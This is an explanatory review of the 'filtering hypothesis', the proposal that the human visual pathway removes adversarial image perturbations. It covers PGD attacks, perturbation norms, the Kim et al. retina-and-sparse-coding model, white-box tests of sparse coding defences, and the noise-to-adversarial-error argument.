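# Whether the human visual system filters out adversarial perturbations

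## Adversarial perturbations, the primate visual pathway, and three meanings of filtering

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, found by optimisation and meant to alter the response of a network, a neuron or an observer. The term comes from work on artificial neural networks that classify photographs. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy and colleagues, reported that changes too slight for a person to notice could make an otherwise accurate network misclassify an image, and suggested that nearly every test image could be altered this way.

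People who look at the altered images usually still see the original object. To explain this, Kim and colleagues proposed in 2020 that mechanisms in the human visual pathway filter out the perturbation's signal, an idea called the filtering hypothesis. Researchers have since looked for the filter in models of the eye and cortex, brain scans, recordings from monkey neurons and tests of human choice. Their results are hard to compare without knowing how large each perturbation was and which system the experimenters computed it for, so this report first explains how perturbations are computed.

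### How a perturbation is computed

An image classifier turns pixel values into a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. A loss is a number that measures how badly this output fits the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to that label, so it is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels.

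Both procedures follow a gradient. For an attack, the gradient has one number per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a simple attack called the fast gradient sign method, which raises each pixel value by a small amount ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative.

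They explain why such a crude method works by considering a unit that multiplies n inputs by weights of average magnitude m and adds up the products. Changing each input by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, moves the sum by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so many changes, each too faint to see, add up to a large one. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If the weights all have equal magnitude, random signs typically move the sum by εm√n, which is 388 times less for an image of this size.

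Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues found that digit-reading networks misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images after standard training, 86.2% after training on noisy images, and 17.9% after training on adversarial images.

Most later work replaces the single step with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. It runs as follows:

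1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the permitted distance of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project: push any value that has strayed past the limit ε back to the limit.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the loss levels off or after a set number of rounds.

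In symbols, one round is x′ = Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)) ), where L is the loss, θ the network's weights, y the correct label, α the step size and Π the projection. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues limited the change in each value to 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale and used a step of 2. A value that starts at 100 and moves upward every round reaches 108 after four rounds and stays there. The later rounds still matter because the gradient changes as the image changes, and some values reverse direction. Restarting the procedure from 100,000 random points around a single image gave tightly clustered final losses, which is the main reason to think that other gradient methods would do little better.

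This version is untargeted, meaning it raises the loss for the correct label, whatever answer the network then gives. A targeted attack chooses the wrong answer in advance and lowers the loss for that class by stepping against the gradient. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, perturbed pictures of cats towards "dog", and dogs towards "cat", before showing them to people. Targeted attacks suit such experiments because researchers can test whether people's mistakes favour the chosen class. Any degradation of a picture may cause mistakes, but only a specific signal should bias them towards one class.

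### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Two measures of perturbation size are common, both with pixel values rescaled to between 0 and 1. The l-infinity size is the largest change to any single value. The l2 size is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so if each one changes by ε, the l2 size is ε × √150,528, or about 388ε.

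| Change to a 224 by 224 colour image | l2 size |
|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1.73 |
| 2/255 on every value | 3.0 |
| 4/255 on every value | 6.1 |
| 8/255 on every value | 12.2 |
| 16/255 on every value | 24.3 |
| 32/255 on every value | 48.7 |

The single pixel has an l2 size of 1.73 because its three colour values each change by 1, and √3 = 1.73. An l2 size of 1 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about two thirds of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The conversions give the maximum l2 size for each l-infinity limit, since an attack need not change every pixel by the full limit. They also depend on resolution, because doubling the image's width and height doubles the l2 size for the same change per value.

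A large enough perturbation can change what a picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) edited two photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for training classifiers, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in one and a hermit crab with a strawberry in the other. These changes had l2 sizes of 19 and 22. Random noise of the same l2 size was imperceptible when added to the same photographs.

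Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) argued in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* that with an l2 limit above 20, anyone can change people's answers in an experiment by pasting in the target object, without a model of vision to guide the attack. The arithmetic supports this. In a 224 by 224 image, an l2 of 20 allows a change of half the full range, in all three colours, across a patch about 23 pixels on a side. An l2 of 3 allows the same change in only 12 pixels in total.

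Their example was the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, whose limit of 32/255 they convert to 48.7. The argument only partly applies to that experiment. Pasting in a pineapple changes a few pixels by a large amount, which a limit of 32/255 on each value rules out. But faint changes spread over the whole picture can also add content. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower-curtain print. The point about pasting also depends on the object being small, and two photographs are not enough to set a threshold for all images. It seems fair to expect any experiment with a limit this large to include a control that rules out the possibility that the perturbation drew the target or covered up the original.

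### White-box attacks, transfer attacks and robust networks

PGD is a white-box attack, meaning it needs full access to the system under attack, in this case to compute the gradient. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one system and tries it on another. Perturbations often transfer between networks, even ones with different designs. Nobody can directly measure the gradient of a neuron's firing with respect to the pixels of an image, so attacks on brains start from a network that models the brain.

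The main defence is adversarial training. Each training step runs an attack on the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, the goal is to find the weights θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all permitted perturbations δ.

The result is an adversarially trained, or robust, network, though it is only partly robust. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under white-box attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four strong ImageNet networks trained against changes of 4/255. The best classified 79.7% of clean images correctly and 62.3% under a standard battery of attacks of that size. Biological studies use robust networks as a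 benchmark for the sensitivity of neurons and as a source of perturbations to test on primates.

### From the retina to inferior temporal cortex

Light falls on the photoreceptors of the retina. After several layers of processing, retinal ganglion cells send the signal down the optic nerve to the lateral geniculate nucleus. This relay in the thalamus passes the signal to the primary visual cortex, V1, at the back of the brain. A V1 neuron responds to a small part of the visual field, and mostly to edges or stripes of a certain orientation and fineness. From V1, the signal continues along the ventral visual stream, the chain of areas that supports object recognition. It passes through V2 and V4, where neurons respond to textures, curves and parts of shapes, and then reaches the inferior temporal cortex, or IT.

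Inferior temporal (IT) cortex is the last stage of this chain in monkeys, and its neurons respond to complex objects. Guo and colleagues place it about six anatomical stages deep and loosely compare it to the network layer just before the final classification. *Selective behavioral deficits from focal inactivation of primate inferior temporal (IT) cortex* (Rajalingham, Lee and DiCarlo, 2018) notes that the combined activity of many IT neurons predicts how well primates recognise objects. Humans have comparable object-selective regions along the underside of the temporal lobe.

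The primate visual pathway differs from a typical network in ways that matter for filtering. Visual acuity is high in roughly the central five degrees of the visual field and falls off outside it, so the eye does not transmit fine detail towards the edge of a picture. The cortex also has many more feedback connections than feedforward ones, whereas the networks that Elsayed and colleagues attacked had no feedback. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the retina as receiving no feedback from the cortex. If so, a filter in the retina can act only on properties of the light pattern, such as its fineness or contrast, and not on what the object is.

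### What each kind of experiment can detect

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Unlike an electrode, it covers the whole human visual system at once, and it can show whether the pattern of activity in V1 differs between a clean and a perturbed image. But each measured point, or voxel, pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons over several seconds. If a perturbation excites some of those neurons and quiets their neighbours, the voxel may not change, so a null result from fMRI is weak evidence that a signal is absent.

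Researchers often analyse brain scans with representational similarity analysis. They measure how much the responses to each pair of images differ, which gives a table of 4,950 differences for 100 images. They then compare this table with one from another brain area, another condition or a layer of a network, without having to match individual voxels to individual network units. If perturbed images change the network's table but not the brain's, the two systems treat the perturbation differently, though the comparison doesn't explain why.

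An encoding model predicts the response of each voxel or neuron to an image. It passes the image through a fixed network and takes a weighted sum of one layer's activity. The prediction is differentiable with respect to the pixels, so a researcher can use PGD to make an image that should raise or lower a real neuron's response.

The weak point of the method is the model. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, built encoding models of face, body and scene regions from 14 networks and from robust versions of one design. Standard and robust models predicted fMRI responses about equally well. Yet perturbations with an l2 norm of 5, below what observers could detect in a pilot test, greatly changed the predictions of standard models and had much less effect on those of robust models. Perturbations computed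 for one standard model often failed on another. A model can evidently predict responses to ordinary photographs well and still have the wrong gradient, so when a perturbation from such a model fails to change a neuron's response, the model may be at fault.

Each electrode in monkey cortex records spikes from one neural site, usually a few neighbouring neurons, with millisecond timing. The timing matters because a response can change as it unfolds. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) describes face cells in macaques that first respond to any object and then rapidly become selective for faces. Similarly, a perturbation could be detectable in the first spikes but not a moment later, and fMRI would blur the two stages together. However, an electrode array samples only a tiny fraction of IT.

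None of this measures how the observer interprets the image. Forced-choice tests do, and they can detect influences too weak to change what people report seeing. Elsayed and colleagues briefly flashed an image and asked people to choose between two classes. In some trials, both classes were wrong. For example, people saw an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog", so any bias towards "dog" had to come from the perturbation.

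In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) also showed people two versions of one picture side by side, without a time limit, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. A bias in such a test shows that some of the signal influenced the decision, but not that the person saw a cat. When the only options are the true class and the target, errors may rise only because the perturbation degraded the picture, so these experiments include control images with the same perturbation flipped.

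### Early suppression, late correction and different features

"Filtering" can mean at least three things, and they put the work in different places.

In the early-suppression sense of filtering, the retina or early visual cortex removes the adversarial signal before it reaches object-selective areas. Yue and colleagues argue that electrical junctions between neighbouring photoreceptors do this in part, by smoothing the image and so attenuating adversarial noise. Their evidence comes from neural networks that receive images through a simulated retina. It shows that such a filter could help, but leaves open whether the eye's own circuits filter adversarial noise this way. Loss of acuity away from the centre of gaze would also count as early suppression, even though it removes all fine detail and isn't specific to attacks.

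In late correction, the signal reaches IT, but processing there or afterwards cancels its effect on judgement. Guo and colleagues raise the possibility of error correction across the population of IT neurons or in an area that reads them out. Part of this could be simple averaging. If a decision depends on a weighted sum over thousands of neurons, a perturbation that greatly changes one neuron's response hardly changes the sum. Feedback could also contribute. This is testable because feedback takes time, so people should be more susceptible to the perturbation when they glimpse the image briefly before a masking pattern.

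The different-features reading involves no filter. It grew out of a result about networks by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label on average, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted perturbation. They argued that many useful features are not robust. To show this, they perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. The whole set looked mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it classified unaltered test images with good accuracy.

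So the perturbations carried real information about the classes that people make little use of. This also explains why perturbations transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same fragile features. A human observer who gives those features little weight doesn't need to filter the perturbations out.

Not every perturbation fits this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one set of weights and use no feature of the data. Human immunity to these bugs needs little explanation, because there is no reason to expect a brain to share that blind spot.

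| Reading | Early visual cortex | IT | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early suppression | Nearly the same response to perturbed and original images | No shift | No effect, even in forced choice |
| Late correction | Perturbation present | Responses shift | Little effect; more when viewing is brief |
| Different features | Perturbation present, like any faint texture of equal contrast | Little shift for perturbations made for standard networks; more for ones built on features primates use | Follows the shift in IT |

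Behaviour alone cannot distinguish the three readings, because people could easily name the original object under any of them. If IT barely responds to the perturbation, that is evidence against late correction, but it is consistent with both other readings. Distinguishing those two requires looking for the perturbation in early cortex, or computing one for the primate brain itself and testing whether it affects the brain's responses. More than one reading can also be true, since the eye could blur away part of a perturbation and the cortex could give little weight to the rest.

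### Whether primates share the weakness of networks, or have their own

People often conflate two questions about susceptibility. The transfer question is whether perturbations made for artificial networks affect primates. The worst-case question is whether any equally small perturbation affects them, including one made for the primate brain.

The robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows how much measured accuracy can depend on where the perturbations are computed. When they were computed on a copy trained only on ordinary images, the robust network's accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 87.3% on clean images. Anyone who ran only that test would have concluded that the network was nearly immune. Perturbations computed on the network itself, with the same seven steps and the same size limit, cut its accuracy to 50.0%. A person who correctly identifies images made to fool a standard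 network has passed only the equivalent of the first test.

Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier of high-dimensional inputs, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it makes some errors under ordinary corruptions such as random noise. People make such errors, so if the argument is right, some adversarial perturbations must fool them too. The argument does not establish how small those perturbations would be, and, as Veerabadran and colleagues point out, it does not imply that humans and networks are susceptible to the same ones.

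The filtering hypothesis began as an answer to the transfer question, but its early-suppression reading also tends to imply an answer to the worst-case question, because a retina that removes faint, fine-grained signals should remove them wherever they come from. Guo and colleagues tested this by computing perturbations for single sites in monkey IT, and found that responses shifted at l2 sizes as small as 1. They used an imperfect model to guide the attacks, so the shifts they measured are a lower bound on what a white-box attack could do.

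## The filtering hypothesis: the 2020 retina-to-cortex model of Kim and colleagues

The filtering hypothesis comes from a computer simulation, not from an experiment on eyes or brains. *Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples* (Kim, Rego and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation of the path from the retina to the visual cortex. A standard network classified more adversarially perturbed photographs correctly after they had passed through the simulation.

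They concluded from this that humans do not see most adversarial perturbations at all, and that the signal "probably does not even reach the cortex". They reject the idea that people see a perturbation and ignore it. This is the strictest form of early suppression, in which the retina filters out the signal. They suggest that if some of the signal does get through, the cortex cleans it up with sparse coding, lateral inhibition and feedback from higher areas. The feedback part is closer to late correction. They also remark that networks use different features from people, which is the third reading. Their results can't distinguish between the three readings.

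Veerabadran and colleagues later summarised the argument as the claim that adversarial perturbations are filtered out somewhere in the human visual pathway. This version is broader and more cautious than the original because it doesn't specify where the filtering happens. Finding the signal in V1 would refute the claim about the retina but not the broader one.

### The simulated retina and relay

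The simulated retina covers a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels with a 128 by 128 grid of identical modules, each receiving a patch of 2 by 2 pixels. The pixel values first drive model cones. Horizontal cells then pool the activity of neighbouring cones and inhibit them, which strengthens edges relative to evenly lit areas.

Bipolar cells then split the signal into an ON pathway, which responds to pixels brighter than mid-grey (128 on the 0-to-255 scale), and an OFF pathway, which responds to darker ones. Both pathways drive the ganglion cells, and amacrine cells inhibit them. Small amacrine cells cut each ganglion cell response short, and larger ones subtract activity from the surrounding area.

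All the cells before the ganglion cells are leaky integrators, meaning their voltage V drifts towards a level set by their inputs:

τ · dV/dt = −V + b + L + (weighted input from other cells)

Here τ sets how fast the voltage changes, b is a constant current, and L is the light input, which only the cones receive. The weights between cells decrease with distance. A ganglion cell follows the same rule until its voltage crosses a threshold, then fires a spike. Kim and colleagues also add random noise to the ganglion cells, as in a real retina.

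The next stage models the lateral geniculate nucleus. It adds up the spikes over 128 ms to produce a grid of spike counts with the same dimensions as the image.

Kim and colleagues list the randomness of retinal cells among the reasons a perturbation might not survive. But summing over time reduces the effect of that randomness. If the noise is independent from one millisecond to the next, its total over 128 ms grows by a factor of about 11 (the square root of 128), while a steady signal, such as a perturbation in a still photograph, grows by a factor of 128.

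More importantly, for colour images the relay uses the spike counts as weights, multiplying the original pixel values by them and sending the product to the cortex. Suppose an attack raises a pixel value from 100 to 105, and the ganglion cell fires 20 spikes either way. The relay then sends 2,100 instead of 2,000, so the 5% change reaches the cortex in full even though the spike count did not change. The weighting can still weaken a perturbation in smooth regions, where the ganglion cells fire little. But because the model feeds the original pixels back in after the retina, it is poor evidence that the retina keeps perturbations out of the cortex.

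### Sparse coding as a filter

The model's cortex uses sparse coding, which describes each image with as few patterns as possible from a large stock. For an input x, it looks for the activities a that minimise

½ ‖x − Da‖² + λ ‖a‖₁

D is the dictionary, a matrix whose columns are small image patterns, and the vector a holds the activity of the unit for each pattern. The product Da is the reconstruction of the image, so the first term measures reconstruction error. The second term is the sum of the activities multiplied by λ, so a pattern is used only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than its activity adds to this term. Training adjusts the dictionary to minimize the sum of the two terms over many images.

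The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more patterns than the input has dimensions. Kim and colleagues point to a similar expansion in macaques, where V1 has about 50 output fibres for every input fibre from the geniculate nucleus.

To find the activities, the model runs the locally competitive algorithm, in which each unit has an internal potential u:

τ · du/dt = −u + Dᵀx − (DᵀDa − a)

The term Dᵀx measures how well each pattern matches the input. The term in brackets is lateral inhibition, through which each active unit suppresses the others in proportion to its own activity and to the overlap between their patterns. A unit stays inactive until its potential u exceeds λ. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (Paiton, Frye and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which the unit's activity above that threshold is u − λ.

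A toy case with two pixels and two units shows how this can drop a weak pattern. Unit 1 stands for pattern 1, (1, 0), and unit 2 stands for pattern 2, (0.6, 0.8). The patterns have an overlap of 0.6, and λ is 1. The clean image is ten times pattern 1, or (10, 0), and the perturbation is 0.5 times pattern 2, or (0.3, 0.4).

| Quantity after settling | Clean image | Perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (10, 0) | (10.3, 0.4) |
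| Match with pattern 1 | 10 | 10.3 |
| Match with pattern 2 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Activity of unit 1 | 9 | 9.3 |
| Inhibition of unit 2 (0.6 × activity of unit 1) | 5.4 | 5.58 |
| Potential of unit 2 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Activity of unit 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | (9, 0) | (9.3, 0) |

Thresholding alone would not remove the perturbation. The two patterns overlap, so unit 2 matches even the clean image at 6, and without inhibition the perturbation would raise its activity from 5 to 5.5. Inhibition from unit 1 cancels most of unit 2's match. The remaining 0.92 is below the threshold, so the change in the second pixel disappears from the reconstruction.

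Sparse coding preserves the full change in the first pixel because the change lies along a pattern that is already active. It therefore does not protect against perturbations that strengthen or weaken patterns the image already contains.

It also fails suddenly. If the perturbation doubles to (0.6, 0.8), the potential of unit 2 crosses the threshold, and the unit settles at an activity of 0.375. Below the threshold, small changes to the pixels don't change unit 2's activity, so its gradient is zero. An attacker who follows the gradient can't tell that a slightly larger change would switch the unit on, so an attack can fail even when a successful perturbation exists nearby.

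The inhibition also takes time to build up. In the toy case, both potentials rise at first, and unit 2 is active for a while before unit 1 suppresses it. A cortex that worked this way could show a brief early trace of the perturbation.

### Top-down feedback

Kim and colleagues stack several of these sparse layers, labelled V1, V2 and V4. Each layer tries to reconstruct the potentials of the layer below, and the part it fails to reconstruct goes back down as inhibition:

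r = u(lower) − D(upper) · a(upper)

V1 activity that V2 can't account for therefore dies down. A second, excitatory connection adds the higher layer's reconstruction to the lower layer's input. The researchers switched this connection off during training so that the model would learn its dictionary from the images and not from its own predictions.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated the excitatory feedback on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Over 4,000 time steps, the feedback pulled untidy digits towards a standard form. When the researchers manually activated the units for "5" or "8" and raised the feedback strength to 10, the model reconstructed those digits from ambiguous images. They compare this effect to hallucination.

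That demonstration also shows the risk of using feedback as a filter. Feedback pulls the lower layers towards whatever the higher layer currently represents. This removes the perturbation if the higher layer represents the right object, but reinforces the mistake if the perturbation has already changed that layer. To motivate the mechanism, Kim and colleagues cite the suggestion by Elsayed and colleagues that feedback connections protect people who have time to look, but their own test on photographs gives little support for it.

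### The test on attacked photographs

The main experiment used 1,000 random photographs from the ImageNet validation set and ResNet50, a convolutional network. ResNet50 classified 56.0% of the photographs correctly before a projected gradient descent attack and 9.5% after it. Kim and colleagues do not report the perturbation size.

They then compared their model with blurring (spatial smoothing), JPEG compression, total variation minimisation (which flattens small fluctuations but keeps strong edges) and an older retina-inspired model, applying each to the attacked images before classification. The table gives the share of images classified correctly on the first guess. For each alternative to their model, it uses the setting that did best under attack.

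| Processing | Clean images | Attacked images | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 9.5% | 46.5 |
| Spatial smoothing | 37.1% | 23.2% | 13.9 |
| JPEG compression | 45.9% | 23.5% | 22.4 |
| Total variation minimisation | 40.8% | 25.3% | 15.5 |
| Older retina model | 36.0% | 24.0% | 12.0 |
| Kim's retina only | 46.8% | 30.2% | 16.6 |
| Kim's retina and sparse coding | 48.8% | 35.4% | 13.4 |
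| Kim's retina, sparse coding and feedback | 48.2% | 35.7% | 12.5 |

The full model had the best accuracy under attack. Most of the improvement came from the retina and relay, which recovered 20.7 percentage points, while sparse coding added 5.2. Feedback added only 0.3 points, or three images out of 1,000, but it lowered the share of attacked images whose correct label was among the top five predictions from 67.7% to 65.4%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that feedback had no significant quantitative effect on these photographs.

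The paper's conclusion overstates the results when it calls the model's output "inherently immune" to adversarial examples. Even with the full model, accuracy under attack was about a quarter lower than on clean images, whereas people usually still name the object in such pictures correctly. The processing itself also lowered accuracy on clean images by nearly 8 points.

The defences that Kim and colleagues compared with their model were also weak. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, had already listed JPEG compression and total variation minimisation among defences that do not improve adversarial robustness. Both had looked effective in earlier tests because they disrupted the attacker's gradient. In Kim's experiment, JPEG compression at the lowest quality still raised accuracy under attack from 9.5% to 23.5%, so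 a gain of that kind can evidently come from processing that offers no lasting protection.

### Why the attacker's access matters

Kim and colleagues computed the perturbations on ResNet50 alone, then ran the perturbed images through their model, so the gradient did not pass through the retina, the relay or the sparse code. This was therefore a transfer attack on the combined system, although an unusually close one, since the attacker had full access to ResNet50.

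The experiment shows that the simulated pathway disrupts perturbations tuned to ResNet50. Nobody searched for small perturbations that would fool the pathway itself, so the experiment doesn't rule them out. This is the relevant kind of test for the transfer question, and the result is mildly encouraging. But the claim of immunity is about the worst case, and the robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows that results for transferred and worst-case perturbations can differ widely.

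Two years earlier, a team that included Kim and Kenyon had been more open about this limit. In *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust to Deep Learning*, Springer, Strauss and colleagues (2018) trained five convolutional networks to tell photographs of the actor Halle Berry from photographs of other people, and compared them with a classifier that took its input from the top layer of a deep sparse coding model. The test set had 150 images, half of them of Berry. The team computed perturbations on one of the convolutional networks, DenseNet121, and tested them on the other classifiers.

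The four other convolutional networks became much less accurate, but the sparse coding model stayed as accurate as before. Its internal activity also barely changed. Relative to the normal spread of activity, its top layer changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.44 for ResNet50 and 0.68 for MobileNet. InceptionV3 changed by only 0.08 yet still lost accuracy, so a small average change doesn't guarantee a stable answer.

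Springer and colleagues then tried to attack the sparse model itself. The gradient was hard to obtain directly, so they estimated it by changing one pixel at a time and recording the effect on the output. The attack worked, and they concluded that the model had resisted transferred perturbations because it relied on different features from the convolutional networks. This different-features explanation was for nearly the same kind of model that Kim and Kenyon later presented as a filter.

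*Perception Over Time* (Daniali and Kim, 2022), a later paper in this line of work, started from evidence that human vision takes in coarse structure before fine detail. Daniali and Kim used a three-layer sparse model that reconstructed each image gradually over 400 time steps. They took ten snapshots of increasing sharpness, trained a separate network on each level of sharpness, and trained a final network to combine the ten sets of features.

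Kim and colleagues tested the combined system on photographs from 30 ImageNet classes. Projected gradient descent, with a perturbation limit of 5 and ten steps, cut the accuracy of a fine-tuned ResNet50 from 78% to 15%. The combined system scored 98.9% on clean images and 76.8% on the attacked ones. The researchers again computed the perturbations on the ResNet50 alone.

Kim and colleagues' own control makes the biological explanation doubtful. When they replaced the sparse snapshots with JPEG copies at ten quality levels, the same architecture also scored 98.9% on clean images, and it scored 83.1% on attacked ones, better than the version modelled on the cortex. Either the benefit comes from combining many degraded versions of a picture, or the perturbations were fragile. A network trained on the highest-quality JPEG copies did better on attacked images (73.3%) than on clean ones (66.3%),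 so the perturbations had almost stopped working as attacks on that network.

### Attacks on the sparse code itself

Other researchers have attacked sparse coding defences with full access to the defence. *Adversarial Defense by Stratified Convolutional Sparse Coding* (Sun, Tsai and colleagues, 2018) describes the one closest to Kim's setup. It rebuilds each image from a small dictionary of 64 smooth patterns before a ResNet50 classifies it. Perturbations computed without access to the defence lowered accuracy on ImageNet only slightly, from 72.1% for clean images to between 67.7% and 71.2% under five attacks. Each of these attacks left an undefended network with less than 14% accuracy.

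Sun and colleagues argued that the defence succeeded because its smooth patterns can't reproduce fine-grained perturbations and because an attacker can't easily get a gradient through the sparse coding step. To test how much the second reason mattered, they used backward pass differentiable approximation, an attack that runs the real defence on the image but substitutes a simple differentiable function when computing the gradient. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 1%. On CIFAR-10, the defence combined with adversarial training kept 42% accuracy at a perturbation limit of about 8/255.

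Kenyon's group at Los Alamos ran similar tests. In *LCANets*, Teti put a sparse coding layer with lateral competition at the front of a convolutional network, and in 2022 presented the first white-box attacks on such a layer, meaning attacks made with full knowledge of it. *LCANets++* (Dibbo, Moore and colleagues, 2023), which Teti and Kenyon co-authored, reports that the networks resisted natural corruptions but were susceptible to white-box attacks.

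Dibbo and colleagues found the same pattern in sound recordings of three spoken words. At a limit of 0.03, a network with one sparse layer classified 92.6% of recordings correctly under a transfer attack and 0.5% under white-box projected gradient descent. A plain network did slightly better in the white-box test, at 2.5%. The transfer attack was weak, since even the plain network still classified 86.4% correctly, but on that test alone the sparse network would have looked more robust.

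A version with sparse coding in several layers kept 56.7% accuracy under the same white-box attack. This is the best result for the idea that stacked competition protects a network, but it may overstate the protection. At a limit of 0.016, the network kept 58.5% accuracy under projected gradient descent and only 41.8% under the single-step fast gradient sign method. An attack with many small steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. When it does worse, the likely cause is misleading gradients, so a better attack might lower the accuracy further.

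Lateral competition seems to provide some protection. Paiton and colleagues compared networks with and without a competitive first layer, matched for trainable weights, accuracy and confidence calibration. They ran a targeted attack through the whole network, with no limit on the size of the perturbation, until the network assigned 90% confidence to the wrong class. Fooling the networks with competition took larger perturbations in all but one comparison.

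Kim and colleagues explain this geometrically. The images that produce the same response in one unit form a surface. For an ordinary unit, which applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of its inputs, this surface is flat, and the quickest way to raise the response is to move parallel to the unit's weights, whatever the starting image. When units compete, the surface curves, because moving away from a unit's preferred pattern activates competing units that inhibit it. An attack then has to move towards the preferred pattern. On MNIST this made the perturbations more meaningful, and a "1" attacked towards "3" began to look like a 3.

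The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 photographs and with deeper classifiers. Because the attacks had no limit, every one had to succeed eventually, so the defence could only make them harder. *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports a larger benefit under white-box attack. Its defence could be tuned to approach the performance of adversarial training, which kept 43.3% accuracy at 8/255, where an undefended network kept none. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) found that accuracy under white-box attack declined more slowly with sparse image features than with dense ones, on digits and on a two-class version of CIFAR. None of these defences is close to immune, and their performance varies a lot, which suggests that the details of the network and the attack matter more than sparsity itself.

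### Errors under noise and errors nearby

Ford and colleagues argue that mistakes under random noise imply errors close to the original image, where an error is an altered image that is misclassified although its correct label hasn't changed. Their argument is a more general reason to doubt that any visual system is immune to adversarial perturbations.

Add Gaussian noise to an image, so that every pixel value changes by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. Now assume that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, and call its distance from the clean image d. Only one component of the noise matters, namely the one pointing straight at the boundary. That component has standard deviation σ however many pixels there are, and a noisy copy is an error when the component exceeds d. It follows that

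d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It gives the number of standard deviations below the mean that cuts off a share μ of the distribution.

If σ = 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the error rate is 1%, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is at an l2 distance of 0.23. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, where n is the number of pixel values. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that is 0.1 × 388, or about 39. A classifier that is right after 99 out of 100 random changes of length 39 therefore has an error about 170 times closer. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by 0.15 of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

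Lowering the error rate moves the nearest error only slightly farther away. With the same noise, an error rate of one in a million puts it at a distance of 0.48. For that distance to reach 3.0, the l2 size of a change of 2/255 on every value, the error rate would have to fall below one in 10¹⁹⁷.

A model can therefore resist random noise and still make errors on images very close to the original. *ConwayNet* (2026) found that lateral inhibition raised the accuracy of shallow convolutional networks under random noise by more than ten percentage points, with a smaller benefit in a deeper network. If such a gain cut the error rate from 30% to 15% at σ = 0.1, the distance to the nearest error would rise from 0.05 to 0.10 under the formula. Springer and colleagues showed that their sparse model withstood random noise matched to the size of their adversarial perturbations. With a flat boundary,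 a model could pass that test on 64 by 64 colour images 99% of the time even if the nearest error were almost 50 times closer to the original image than the noisy images were.

Real boundaries aren't exactly flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line. For a photograph of a panda with noise of σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts an error of that kind at distance 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different error at 0.024.

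The formula worked less well for robust networks. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the line, and its errors were further away than the formula predicted from its accuracy in noise. An adversarially trained MNIST network was a clear exception, because training had made it more robust to small perturbations without improving its accuracy in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a failure of the flatness assumption.

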